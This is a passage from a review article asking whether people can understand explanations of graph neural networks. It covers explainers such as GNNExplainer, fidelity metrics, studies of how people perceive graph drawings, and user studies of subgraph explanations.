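# Can people understand explanations of graph neural networks? Visualisation, symbolic summaries and user studies

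## What does an explanation of a graph model consist of?

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that link them. Atoms and bonds form a graph, and so do scientific papers and the citations between them. Each node usually has features, a vector (list of numbers) that describes, for example, which element an atom is or which words a paper contains. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for this kind of data. It computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the node's own vector with those of its neighbours, and it bases its prediction on the result.

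GNNs mostly perform three tasks. In node classification, the model labels individual nodes. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a friendship network in which a model predicts that one person will play basketball, because many of their friends enjoy ball games. In graph classification, the model labels a whole graph, such as a molecule as mutagenic (liable to cause mutations) or harmless. In link prediction, it estimates whether two nodes should have an edge between them, such as a drug and a disease it might treat.

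People can learn almost nothing from reading the numbers inside a trained GNN. Researchers have therefore written separate programs, called explainers, that search for the part of the input responsible for a prediction. An explainer usually outputs a subgraph explanation, which is a small set of nodes and edges that it marks as responsible.

### Message passing

*Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) showed that at least eight earlier models were variants of a single scheme, message passing. Each round has three steps, which Ying and colleagues write as follows.

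1. **Message.** For each pair of linked nodes $i$ and $j$, the model computes a message from their current vectors $h$ and the type of edge $r$ between them: $m_{ij} = \text{MSG}(h_i, h_j, r_{ij})$.
2. **Aggregation.** Each node pools the messages from its set of neighbours $N_i$, for example by adding or averaging them: $M_i = \text{AGG}(\{m_{ij} : j \in N_i\})$.
3. **Update.** The node's new vector is a function of the pooled message and its old vector: $h_i^{\text{new}} = \text{UPDATE}(M_i, h_i)$.

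A toy graph has four nodes, with edges A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D and a single number on each node. Each message is the neighbour's number, aggregation sums the messages, and the update adds half of that sum to the node's own number.

| Node | Neighbours | Start | Sum of messages, round 1 | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4.75 |
| B | A, C | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
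| C | A, B, D | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6.75 |
| D | C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

D affects A even though they share no edge. D's number, 3, enters C in round 1, and C's new number enters A in round 2. Deleting the edge C–D changes A's final number from 4.75 to 4.0. In general, after $L$ rounds a node's vector depends on everything up to $L$ steps away and nothing beyond. To classify a whole graph, the model merges all the node vectors into one in a final step called the readout.

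Real GNNs use learned weights where the toy has a fixed one half. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type, computes

$$x_i = \sigma\Big(W \sum_{j \in N(i) \cup i} \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, x_j + b\Big)$$

in the form that Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GNN 101*, use for teaching. Here $d$ is a node's number of neighbours, training sets $W$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. None of this arithmetic is hard, but there is a great deal of it. In the sentence graphs that accompany the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), each word is a node with 768 features, so a sentence of ten words enters the network as nearly 8,000 numbers.

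### GNNExplainer

Ying and colleagues presented GNNExplainer in 2019 as the first general method for explaining any GNN on any of the three tasks. The field began with it, and researchers still compare newer methods against it. In July 2026, *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* listed it first among "representative and widely used" baselines, and that November Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni chose it as a test case in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*

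To explain a prediction $Y$ about one node, the method considers only the part of the graph within reach of that node, its computation graph $G_c$. Inside $G_c$ it looks for a small subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that solves

$$\max_{G_S} \; MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S).$$

$MI$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and $H$ is entropy, the measure of that uncertainty. A model that splits its probability evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 90 to 10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Because the trained model is fixed, $H(Y)$ is constant, and the task is to find a fragment that makes the model's prediction as certain as possible.

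But sure of what? Taken literally, the formula rewards confidence in any class, including one the model did not predict for the full graph. Users normally want to know why the model chose the class it chose. For that question Ying and colleagues substitute a loss that falls only when the probability of the chosen class $y$ rises:

$$\min_M \; -\log P_\Phi(Y = y \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M), X = X_c).$$

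$P_\Phi$ is the probability that the GNN assigns, $A_c$ is the table of edges in the computation graph, and $X_c$ contains the graph's node features. The mask $M$ has one adjustable number per edge, and $\sigma$ here maps each number to a value between 0 and 1.

GNNExplainer uses a mask because testing every fragment of a graph is impractical. Even a graph of 20 edges has more than a million subsets of edges. The mask gives each edge a value between 0 and 1, where an edge near 1 counts almost fully and an edge near 0 hardly counts. The program runs the masked graph through the unchanged GNN, calculates how to change each value to make the chosen class more probable, adjusts all the values slightly, and repeats. Penalty terms keep the mask small and push each value towards 0 or 1. A second mask does the same for node features. At the end, the program removes all edges below a threshold.

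This shortcut has two drawbacks. No real input contains an edge at half strength, so the model's response may be partly due to the mask itself, a problem that *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) calls "introduced evidence". The search can also produce different answers from different starting points. When Di Mauro and colleagues ran it five times on each graph, the answers often differed.

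The user sees a drawing of a few nodes and edges, sometimes with a short list of features. On real data, Ying and colleagues capped the subgraph at a size of 10 and the list at five features. For a molecule, the drawing might show a carbon ring and an NO₂ group. The marked edges tend to be connected when the explanation concerns a single node, but they may be scattered in whole-graph tasks. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) made this a main complaint in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, and their own method, SubgraphX, searches only connected subgraphs. Neither SubgraphX nor Ying and colleagues' program states why the marked edges matter or how they work together, and people find a bare subgraph harder to understand than a highlighted photograph or sentence.

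Nobody knows which edges a correct explanation should mark in real data, so Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on graphs built so that the correct edges were known. Their best-known benchmark, BA-Shapes, starts with a random network of 300 nodes and attaches 80 five-node "houses", each a square with a roof on top. The house is a motif, a small pattern of connected nodes that recurs across the data. The benchmark also includes some random edges as noise. The GNN has to label each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house or as not part of one, and the correct explanation for a roof node is taken to be its house. Across four such datasets, GNNExplainer identified the correct edges more accurately than the alternatives, by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0% on the hardest dataset, where the motif was a three-by-three grid.

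The test is easier than real use because Ying and colleagues set the size of the explanation to the true size of the motif, which no ordinary user would know. More seriously, the score compares the explanation with the rule used to build the data, and the trained network may follow a different rule. If the network recognises a roof node by the triangle at the top and ignores the walls, an explainer that marks only the triangle is right about the model but loses points. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* accepts planted motifs only as "reasonable approximations" of the truth. The house benchmark therefore measures plausibility, which is agreement with what people expect. Faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what the model computes, needs a different test.

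### One prediction or many, keeping or changing

The subgraph for a single roof node or a single molecule is a local explanation. A global explanation describes how the model treats a whole class of inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that people need local explanations to justify a decision such as a refused loan, and global ones for scientific understanding or for detecting bias. Global explanations are also useful because a local method yields one picture per prediction, and Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, point out that nobody can look through them all on large datasets.

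Ying and colleagues sketched a way to turn local explanations into a global one, which they describe as a first proposal. They pick a typical node of a class, align the explanations of other nodes with that node's explanation, and take a kind of median, called the prototype. The alignment is difficult because neighbourhoods differ so much. XGNN, a method from 2020, produces a global explanation directly, without local explanations. It trains a generator that adds edges one at a time until the GNN assigns the generated graph to the target class with high probability. Hand-written rules keep the graph sensible, for instance by forbidding an atom more bonds than its valency allows.

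Explanations can also be factual or counterfactual. A factual explanation is a part of the input that is sufficient for the prediction, while a counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would alter the prediction. In the toy graph, suppose the model labels a node "positive" when its number after two rounds exceeds 4.1. A is at 4.75, so it is positive. The edges A–B, A–C and C–D on their own still bring A to 4.25, and no other set of three or fewer edges brings it above 4.1, so the smallest factual explanation has three edges. The smallest counterfactual explanation needs only one edge deletion. Without C–D, A drops to 4.0 and its label changes. Deleting A–B or A–C would also change the label, so which of the three counterfactuals a user gets depends on the program.

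A counterfactual could add edges as well as delete them, since a missing edge may matter as much as a present one. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares methods that can do both.

### Fidelity and sparsity

The usual measure of faithfulness is fidelity, which in its simplest form is the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer from the explanation alone as from the full input. If a GNN labels ten molecules, and repeats its label for eight of them when it receives only the marked bonds, fidelity is 80%. Sparsity is the share of the input that the explanation leaves out. Five marked bonds in a molecule of 20 give a sparsity of $1 - 5/20 = 0.75$. Fidelity needs to be read alongside sparsity, because an explainer that marked the entire molecule would reach a fidelity of 100% without showing which bonds mattered.

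Most papers report changes in the model's probability instead. Suppose the GNN gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.90 for a whole molecule, 0.85 for the marked bonds alone, and 0.30 for the molecule without them. The drop after keeping only the explanation, $0.90 - 0.85 = 0.05$, is usually called Fidelity−. A low value is good because it means the marked bonds are enough for the prediction. The drop after removing the explanation, $0.90 - 0.30 = 0.60$, is Fidelity+, and a high value is good because it means the prediction depends on those bonds.

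Some papers use these names differently, so a reader comparing scores across papers can easily get the direction wrong. *QGShap* (2025), for example, which computes node importance with simulated quantum circuits, swaps plus and minus.

| Source | Name of the score | What happens to the explanation | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* | Fidelity+ | removed | higher |
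| *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* | Fidelity− | kept alone | lower |
| Yuan and colleagues | Fidelity | removed | higher |
| Kakkad and colleagues | Fidelity | kept alone | lower |
| *QGShap* | Fid+ | kept alone | higher |

The formulas differ in other ways too. Kakkad and colleagues compare the model's accuracy on full graphs with its accuracy on the explanations, so errors can cancel. If one explanation turns a right answer wrong and another turns a wrong answer right, the score is zero, which counts as perfect, even though the model changed its answer both times. *QGShap* says Fid− should be low, but its own formula gives a good explanation a high Fid−, because removing that explanation damages the prediction.

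Di Mauro and colleagues show that "removing an edge" can mean two things. Suppose node C in the toy graph averages its neighbours' numbers instead of adding them. It receives 1, 2 and 3, so the average is 2. If the program removes C's edges to A and B by deleting them, C has one neighbour left and the average becomes 3. If the program keeps those edges but sets their messages to zero, the average becomes $(0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1$. Di Mauro and colleagues built one ranking of edges for each kind of removal and scored both rankings both ways. In 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and model, how the two rankings compared depended on the kind of removal used for scoring. Networks that only add up their messages showed no such effect, as the mathematics predicts. A fidelity score from a network that averages or reweights its messages is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports which kind of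 removal it used.

More generally, cutting a graph into pieces produces inputs unlike any in the model's training data, and the model's outputs on them may reflect that difference. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports fidelity for completeness but relies mainly on agreement with human annotations. This avoids the unfamiliar inputs but means judging explanations by their plausibility again.

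Despite these faults, fidelity can reveal weaknesses that tests on planted house motifs miss. In the tests reported in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, GNNExplainer was the best of five methods at recovering the motifs of BA-Community, a dataset made of two BA-Shapes graphs. But on sentences labelled by sentiment, with explanations at a sparsity of 0.7, its Fidelity+ was 0.095, compared with 0.092 for randomly chosen edges and 0.315 for SubgraphX. The survey recommends GNNExplainer as a baseline for node classification only. Outperforming it on whole-graph classification may be weak evidence that a new method is good.

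### Who judges the explanation

None of these calculations involves people. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations into three levels, according to who takes part and what they do.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. A formal quantity such as fidelity or sparsity stands in as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

*Human-grounded* evaluation gives people, often lay people, a simplified task. They may choose the better of two explanations (a preference study), predict the model's output from an input and its explanation (a test of simulatability), or work out what change to the input would produce a different output.

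*Application-grounded* evaluation tests whether explanations help experts do a real task better, such as doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by other people would have helped. Any study that measures whether explanations improve the judgements of lay people or experts is a performance study.

Most research on GNN explanations evaluates them only at the functionally-grounded level. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) generated about two million explanations, using eight explainers on ten tasks, and scored them all automatically. *Graph Data Management and Graph Machine Learning* (2025) notes that few studies involve people and attributes this to the lack of known correct explanations, the complexity of the data and the need for experts.

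Some researchers also defend automatic scores on principle. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* argues that human judgement is slow and subjective, and that an explanation should identify what matters to the model, regardless of what people find important. This argument is sound for faithfulness, since nobody can tell from a drawing whether the network used the marked bonds, but it doesn't address whether people understand the drawing. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a proxy most appropriate once tests with people have validated it. Sparsity, for example, is a fair proxy for readability only if people find smaller subgraphs easier to read, which a sparsity score cannot establish.

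Studies that do involve people often have few participants, who may be closely connected to the research. *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) compares a new method with GNNExplainer on ten node-classification cases, using its own authors as the domain experts. One person judged the explanations for a citation network, and four judged those for a network of Amazon products. The judges did not know which method had produced which subgraph, which guards against bias, though people who have built an explainer may still recognise its style.

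## Why is a graph explanation harder to read than a highlighted picture or sentence?

If a program explains an image classifier by highlighting a dog's ear, or a text classifier by bolding the word "dreadful" in a film review, anyone can see what the model is supposed to have relied on. Readers can't tell whether it really did, but they understand the explanation. People often don't understand a subgraph explanation even that well. Five dark dots and six lines may mean nothing to the person looking at them, even if they show exactly what the network used.

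Kakkad and colleagues write that graph data, unlike text and images, "cannot be perceived by human senses". They conclude that judging explanations by eye often takes expert guidance, which makes it hard to use large numbers of paid online participants. The claim about the senses isn't literally true, because people can look at a drawing of a graph. Unlike a photograph, though, a node-link drawing (dots joined by lines) usually doesn't look like what it represents. Much of what people see in the drawing, such as which dot is at the top, is not in the data.

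*From Text to Graph* (2025), which proposes GNNs for language tasks, makes the opposite claim, that graphs are easier to explain than text. It argues that the calculation is easier to trace because each node takes in information only from its neighbours, and that explanations take less computation because GNNs are usually smaller than language models. These advantages help a program produce an explanation but have no bearing on whether a person can read it.

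Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues (2024), in *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations*, divide the reader's problem into three difficulties:

- **Perception.** People struggle to compare two graphs, because the same subgraph can take different shapes on the page.
- **Cognitive workload.** A subgraph is a combination of nodes and edges, and working through such combinations becomes tiring.
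- **Spatial awareness.** The reader has to keep track of how several connected nodes lie relative to one another, which a flat drawing may not support well.

Habibi and colleagues argued for this list of difficulties but did not test it on users. Research on network drawing gives some evidence for the first two, although most of it is not about GNNs. The third has less support, and they use it mainly to argue for three-dimensional displays.

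### One graph, many drawings

Pixels in an image have fixed positions, and words in a sentence have a fixed order. Nodes in a graph have neither, so a drawing program has to choose where to put them. For example, the six edges of the house in the BA-Shapes benchmark can also be drawn as a pentagon with one diagonal. Someone who has learned to look for houses will probably miss the pentagon version, although its edges are the same.

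Miller, Ghoniem and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Small Sub-graphs*, measured how much this matters. They used five motifs: a star, a cycle, a double cycle, a clique (every node linked to every other) and a bi-clique (two groups, with every node in one linked to every node in the other). They placed each motif in a 50-node graph and coloured its nodes black and the rest grey, which is close to what a GNN explainer displays. Thirty people per motif saw pairs of these drawings for four seconds each and rated the two motifs on a scale from "identical" to "completely different".

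Redrawing a motif in another shape made it significantly harder for people to recognise that the structure was the same, but rotating it made no significant difference. People also mistook different motifs for the same one when the drawings looked alike.

The scoring used graph edit distance, here the number of edges by which two motifs differ. For a pair that differed by one edge, answering "similar" earned full marks and "identical" earned 0.6. For every motif except the double cycle, people judged an altered version more accurately when it was drawn in roughly its original shape than when it was drawn in a new one. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend drawing identical motifs identically and nearly identical ones nearly identically. An explainer that outputs a list of edges doesn't help with this, because the list contains no positions.

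Miller and colleagues chose the very short limit of four seconds after a pilot study, so that the task would be neither too easy nor too hard. They regard the comparison as simple for anyone with time to think. The experiment is therefore much closer to skimming 50 explanations to find out what they have in common than to a doctor's careful study of one.

It is also unclear whether edit distance is the right standard. *Visual Similarity Perception of Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2017) points out that nobody knew whether such mathematical measures match the criteria people use to compare drawings. Deleting one edge from a cycle is a single edit, but it turns the cycle into a chain, which a person could reasonably call a big change.

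### Nodes with nothing to read

According to *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, every node in BA-Shapes and several similar benchmarks starts with the same features, a vector of ones. Both the GNN and the reader therefore have only the pattern of edges to go on. Highlighting a single node is nearly pointless because it differs from the others only in its position, whereas a highlighted word means something even without the words around it.

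Real data often have the opposite problem. Lu and colleagues observe that node features are typically high-dimensional, unlike the single numbers in teaching examples. An explainer can list the five most influential features, but "feature 412" is useful only to someone with a key that says what it means. For a citation network, the key may be a list of words. The sentence graphs described earlier represent each word with 768 numbers, and the data include no key for them. A language model produced those numbers, and an individual number may not correspond to anything a person could name.

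A graph explanation can be hard to read even when the nodes carry readable text. *GraphNarrator* (2024) deals with such graphs, where an explainer can highlight individual words. Because a prediction may depend on many nodes at once, the highlighted words are scattered over many texts, repeat one another and never form a statement. Cedro and Martens (2024), in *GraphXAIN*, similarly consider subgraphs and importance scores too technical for people who are not data scientists, and propose written narratives. Both papers use these criticisms to justify a new method, so the criticisms should not count as independent evidence.

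### Neighbourhoods that outgrow the page

Suppose every node in a network has 20 neighbours. A GNN with two rounds of message passing can then use information from the node itself, its 20 neighbours and up to $20 \times 19 = 380$ of their neighbours, for a total of up to 401 nodes. A third round adds up to $380 \times 19 = 7{,}220$ more. Real neighbourhoods overlap, so the true numbers are usually lower, but they still grow quickly. Most people can read 401 words in a few minutes, but a drawing of 401 nodes is much harder to read.

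In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked for the point at which node-link drawings stop being useful. They showed 22 people 42 networks of 25 to 175 nodes and asked for the length of the shortest path between two highlighted nodes, with "unsure" as an allowed answer. A reader of a GNN explanation has a similar task when working out how one node's information could have reached another.

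| Edges per node | Size from which people were wrong or unsure more than half the time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 nodes |
| 4 | 75 nodes |
| 6 | 50 nodes |

With six edges per node and 75 or more nodes, accuracy was about 17%, the same as guessing among the six possible answers. The networks were generated with the Barabási–Albert model, which produces random networks where a few nodes have many edges. The same model generates the base graph of BA-Shapes, which is far larger than any network in the experiment.

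Yoghourdjian and colleagues also recorded brain activity and pupil size, which tend to rise with mental effort. Pupil size and most of the brain measures increased as the networks became harder, then fell for the hardest ones, probably because participants had given up. This gives some support to Habibi and colleagues' point about workload.

Features of the whole drawing, such as its size and the number of crossing lines, generally affected difficulty more than features of the path itself. Colouring the important edges in a crowded drawing may therefore help the reader less than hiding everything else.

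These thresholds may not hold for other readers or tools. All 22 participants had a background in computer science, so lay readers might do worse. Participants also could not move nodes or highlight neighbours, and interactive software might help. There is little else to compare the thresholds with. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of experiments on node-link drawings, found that researchers rarely test the limits of size directly and tend to stay within sizes they assume to be usable.

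A typical subgraph explanation is also far below any of these limits. Ten nodes are too few to form a hairball, the usual name for a drawing too tangled to follow. Size becomes a problem when the reader wants to check why the explainer marked these ten nodes and not the other 391, because that means looking at the other nodes too.

### Would a table of links be easier?

The main alternative to a node-link drawing is an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column per node and a mark wherever two nodes share an edge. The four-node toy graph from the previous section looks like this:

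| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | ● | ● | |
| **B** | ● | | ● | |
| **C** | ● | ● | | ● |
| **D** | | | ● | |

A matrix has no crossing lines, however many edges the graph has, but following a path in it is awkward. To get from D to A, the reader finds the mark in D's row, sees that it is in column C, moves to C's row and finds the mark under A, whereas in a drawing the reader just follows two lines. The order of the rows and columns is also arbitrary. These four nodes can be arranged in 24 orders, and a group that forms a block in one order may be scattered in another.

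*Evaluating Multivariate Network Visualization Techniques* summarises an experiment by Ghoniem and colleagues that compared drawings and matrices of networks with 20 to 100 nodes. Drawings were better for small, sparse networks, and matrices gave more accurate answers for larger or denser ones. On path tasks, however, people did better with drawings at every size and density.

*Node-link or Adjacency Matrices*, by Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov, reports a much larger comparison, with 864 online participants and 14 tasks. One network had 258 cooking ingredients, linked when recipes often combine them, and the other had 332 US airports. Participants could zoom and highlight nodes in both formats. They were more accurate with drawings in five of the tasks about connections, such as picking out all the neighbours of a node, and more accurate with matrices in three. Matrices were better in two of the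 four tasks about groups of nodes.

A drawing of the graph is better than a matrix for showing how node D influenced node A, because influence in a GNN travels along paths. A matrix is more promising when the explanation is a dense cluster.

These experiments also narrow the claim about crowdsourcing. Both Okoe and colleagues and Miller and colleagues recruited ordinary people online and got usable results about reading networks. Okoe and colleagues chose ingredients and airports partly because people can relate to them. But an online crowd cannot easily judge whether a marked link between two proteins is a sensible reason for a diagnosis. That judgement would need a biologist even if the explanation were a paragraph of text.

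### Reasons that no single edge shows

Some explanations would be hard to draw even with a few clearly named nodes, because of the aggregation step in message passing. Kakkad and colleagues describe the GCN's aggregation as a mean, which depends on proportions.

Suppose a model labels a paper "physics" when more than 60% of the papers it cites are about physics. One paper cites ten others, seven of them about physics. No single citation determines its label. Deleting one physics citation leaves six out of nine (67%), and deleting a second leaves five out of eight (63%), so the label stays the same. It changes only after a third deletion, which leaves four out of seven (57%).

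A search for the smallest sufficient subgraph produces a misleading explanation here. If the program keeps one physics citation and deletes the other nine citations, the share of physics papers rises to 100%, and the model gives the same label. The smallest factual explanation is therefore a drawing of the paper with a single citation, and it scores perfectly on fidelity. A reader would naturally conclude that one physics citation is enough, but a paper with one physics citation and nine from other fields would not get the label.

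Adding up messages causes a related problem with counts. If the model instead requires at least three physics citations, any three of the seven are enough, so there are 35 equally small explanations. The user sees one of them and can't tell from it that the other four citations could have played the same role.

Highlighted sentences can mislead in the same way, for instance when a model counts positive words, but the problem is harder to avoid in GNNs because every round of message passing includes pooling. A thick line between two dots cannot express a reason such as "more than 60% of the citations are to physics papers", which a sentence can state exactly.

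### When the graph is made of sentences

Giving people the same content as a graph and as text can show whether the graph format itself is the obstacle. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *GRAPHIONALE*, using reasons written by a large language model. The graphs are argument maps, in which each node is a statement and each edge shows that one statement supports another or counts against it. The model is therefore not a graph model, and the graphs are not parts of its input.

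The 204 participants worked on either logic puzzles in words or visual puzzles in which they completed a pattern of shapes. Half the groups saw the reasons as a graph and half as organised text. For each of 15 questions, participants gave an initial answer, read the reasons and then decided whether to change their answer. In five of the questions, the reasons supported a wrong answer, to test whether people noticed.

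| | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the AI's wrong answers, graph compared with text | 13 percentage points more often | 23 percentage points less often |
| Satisfaction, graph compared with text | lower | higher |
| Mental effort, graph compared with text | higher | higher |

For verbal puzzles, the benefit came from the hard questions, where graphs raised the correction rate by 18 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a diagram helps when its structure matches that of the problem. An argument map lays out the steps of a verbal deduction so that a reader can check them one by one. In a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn shapes into statements and keep going back to the picture. Participants in the visual puzzle group asked for highlights on the picture itself.

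The results suggest that people can use graphs. When the nodes held readable statements and the task suited the format, people did better with a graph than with text that had the same content. But the graph took more effort and people liked it less, so measuring preference alone would have led to the wrong choice of format for both kinds of puzzle.

The comparison with GNN explanations is limited because the layout here followed the logic of an argument and software kept the number of nodes small. In an earlier design study with ten people, some complained that full sentences in the nodes felt like reading the text again, so the final version shortened them and showed the rest on demand. The experiment also could not test faithfulness, because the language model wrote the reasons to fit answers that the researchers had picked.

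### Graphs whose nodes have names

Knowledge graphs are a better test of Kakkad and colleagues' claim, because their nodes are named things and their edges are named relations. For *Knowledge Graphs in Practice*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people who work with such graphs in eight organisations. Node-link drawings were by far the most common display, but 12 of the 19 said that end users cannot interpret them when they contain thousands of nodes or more. One team had put considerable effort into an interactive graph interface, but its users preferred a table. Another interviewee had seen users lose trust in the results when the displayed graph became too complex.

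So names alone do not make a large graph readable, though the evidence for this is mostly second-hand. Only two of the 19 interviewees were what Li and colleagues call consumers, people who use the results without building or analysing the graph. The others reported what they had seen of their users, and ten of the 19 worked for the same organisation.

One team of biologists in the same interviews had success displaying its data on a standard map of biochemical pathways that its members already knew. Ordinary layout programs may place the nodes differently each time the graph loads, so users have to find their way around again. The map never changes, so a highlighted region is always where a biologist expects it. Li and colleagues compare this to showing a route on a road map.

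Molecules have similar advantages for people who know chemistry, because the nodes are elements and chemists share conventions for drawing them. According to the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, judging an explanation still requires knowing which chemical groups matter for the property in question.

The same survey also introduced three sets of graphs made from sentences, which anyone can read, so that people can check whether an explainer has picked out the words that express an opinion. Graphs in one set, Graph-SST2, have about ten words on average. A grammar program produces the edges, but the datasets leave out the type of each grammatical relation because most GNNs cannot use it. A reader can still make sense of a marked edge between "not" and "funny" by putting the words back into the sentence.

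Kakkad and colleagues list MNIST-75sp among the datasets that researchers judge by eye. Each graph represents an image of a handwritten digit as up to 75 patches, each with a brightness and a position. If a program draws the patches at their original positions, the digit reappears.

These graphs are readable because people can turn them back into a sentence or a picture. The difficulty therefore varies a great deal with the data, and good results on these graphs may not carry over to graphs that can't be turned back into something familiar. For example, a method whose explanations look clear on film reviews could produce unreadable ones on a network of bank transfers.

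Only part of the difficulty comes from graphs themselves. No graph has a built-in layout, although a convention such as the biochemical map can supply one, and a GNN's pooling can hide the reason for a prediction even when the labels are good. Nameless nodes, unreadable features and huge neighbourhoods occur only in some datasets. Kakkad and colleagues' claim applies well to an unlabelled network of several hundred nodes, but hardly at all to the graph of a ten-word sentence.

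## Do people understand and accept plain subgraph explanations?

Researchers who show people subgraph explanations nearly always ask for their opinions, such as which explanation is best, how they would rate it out of ten, or whether they would accept it. The answers are usually favourable, and usually about a method the researchers have just invented. It is much less clear whether people understand the explanations, since people can pick the neatest of three drawings without knowing what the model would do with another graph.

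### Ten readers and five papers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, varied the quality of subgraph explanations on purpose and recorded how people reacted. They computed two properties of each subgraph beforehand. The first is how closely the GNN's output on the subgraph matches its output on the full graph:

$$\nu(G_S) = -\big(KL(y \,\|\, y') + KL(y' \,\|\, y)\big).$$

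Here $y$ and $y'$ are the class probabilities from the full graph and from the subgraph, and $KL$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A perfect match scores 0, and anything worse is negative. Liu and colleagues call a subgraph simulatable if it is small and scores well on this formula. The formula measures a kind of fidelity, since no person simulates anything in the calculation.

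The second property, counterfactual relevance, is how much the match suffers when part of the subgraph goes missing. If $\tilde{G}_S$ is what remains and $|\Delta|$ is the size of the missing part, then

$$\mu = \frac{\nu(G_S) - \nu(\tilde{G}_S)}{|\Delta|}.$$

Suppose a GNN with two classes gives probabilities of 90% and 10% on the full graph and 80% and 20% on the subgraph, so that $\nu = -0.08$. Deleting two edges from the subgraph changes the output to 30% and 70%. This lowers $\nu$ to $-1.83$, so the relevance of those edges is $(-0.08 + 1.83)/2 \approx 0.87$. Deleting two other edges instead changes the output only to 75% and 25%, for a relevance of 0.04, so only the first pair looks like a cause of the prediction.

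Liu and colleagues expected people to judge an explanation in two stages, which they linked to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. People would first check quickly whether the subgraph gives the same prediction. They would make the effort to imagine the graph with a piece missing only if the prediction matched.

Liu and colleagues took their test material from Cora, a citation network whose papers fall into seven classes. For each of five papers, they generated one low-fidelity and one high-fidelity subgraph, making ten cases. Each case consisted of four drawings: the large graph, the explaining subgraph, and two reduced versions of the subgraph, one with higher counterfactual relevance than the other. Colours showed each node's class as predicted by the GNN, and a histogram beside each drawing gave the paper's probabilities for the seven classes.

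The participants had experience with Google Scholar and thought they were evaluating a graph-based search engine. They practised on two extra cases. Liu and colleagues did not take part themselves, and they dropped one person who had given the same response to every question, which left ten. After each case, participants answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

1. How well does the subgraph reproduce the prediction from the large graph?
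2. How important to the subgraph's histogram was the part missing from the first reduced version?
3. How important was the part missing from the second reduced version?
4. How far would you accept the probabilities if they came from the subgraph instead of the large graph?

Acceptance, the fourth answer, was clearly higher for the high-fidelity subgraphs ($t = -6.4$ for low against high). Fidelity and counterfactual relevance also interacted strongly ($p < 0.00001$ in a two-way analysis of variance, which tests whether the effect of one factor depends on the other). A highly relevant counterfactual raised acceptance further when fidelity was high, but at low fidelity the ratings were mixed regardless of the counterfactual's relevance. People also found the missing part more convincing as a cause when its computed relevance was higher ($p < 0.01$).

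Liu and colleagues conclude that simulatability is necessary but not sufficient for acceptance, and that counterfactual relevance adds to acceptance once an explanation is simulatable. "Necessary" is too strong, because some participants gave a 4 or 5 to subgraphs that reproduced the prediction badly.

The tiny p-values are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 100 answers to each question come from only ten people looking at subgraphs for five papers. Someone who is generous about one case will probably be generous about the next, so the answers are not independent. A cautious analysis would reduce each person's answers to a single difference between high and low fidelity. Even if all ten differences pointed the same way, a sign test, which only counts directions, would give $p = 2/2^{10} \approx 0.002$. The same test by paper would give $p \approx 0.06$ if all five differences pointed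 the same way. The effect of fidelity is probably real for these people and these papers, but five papers are weak evidence for a claim about graph explanations in general.

The evidence for the interaction is weaker than the evidence for the main effect. Every case included both a more relevant and a less relevant counterfactual, but participants gave only one acceptance rating per case. It is unclear how the analysis assigned that rating to a level of relevance.

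Participants could answer the first question by comparing the two histograms and ignoring the subgraph. They didn't have to predict the model's outputs, because the histograms showed them. So the experiment gives decent evidence that people care whether an explanation reproduces the model's output, provided they can see both outputs. Users of an ordinary explainer see only the marked nodes and edges, so they cannot notice a bad match. Printing the two sets of probabilities next to the subgraph would be an easy improvement.

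### Voting for the best drawing

Other researchers have put several explanations side by side and asked people to choose between them. The largest of these comparisons is in *PaGE-Link* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which explains a predicted link with paths, chains of edges that connect the two nodes. The method prefers short paths and avoids nodes with very many neighbours, such as the research field "computer science", because a path through such a node gives the reader very little information.

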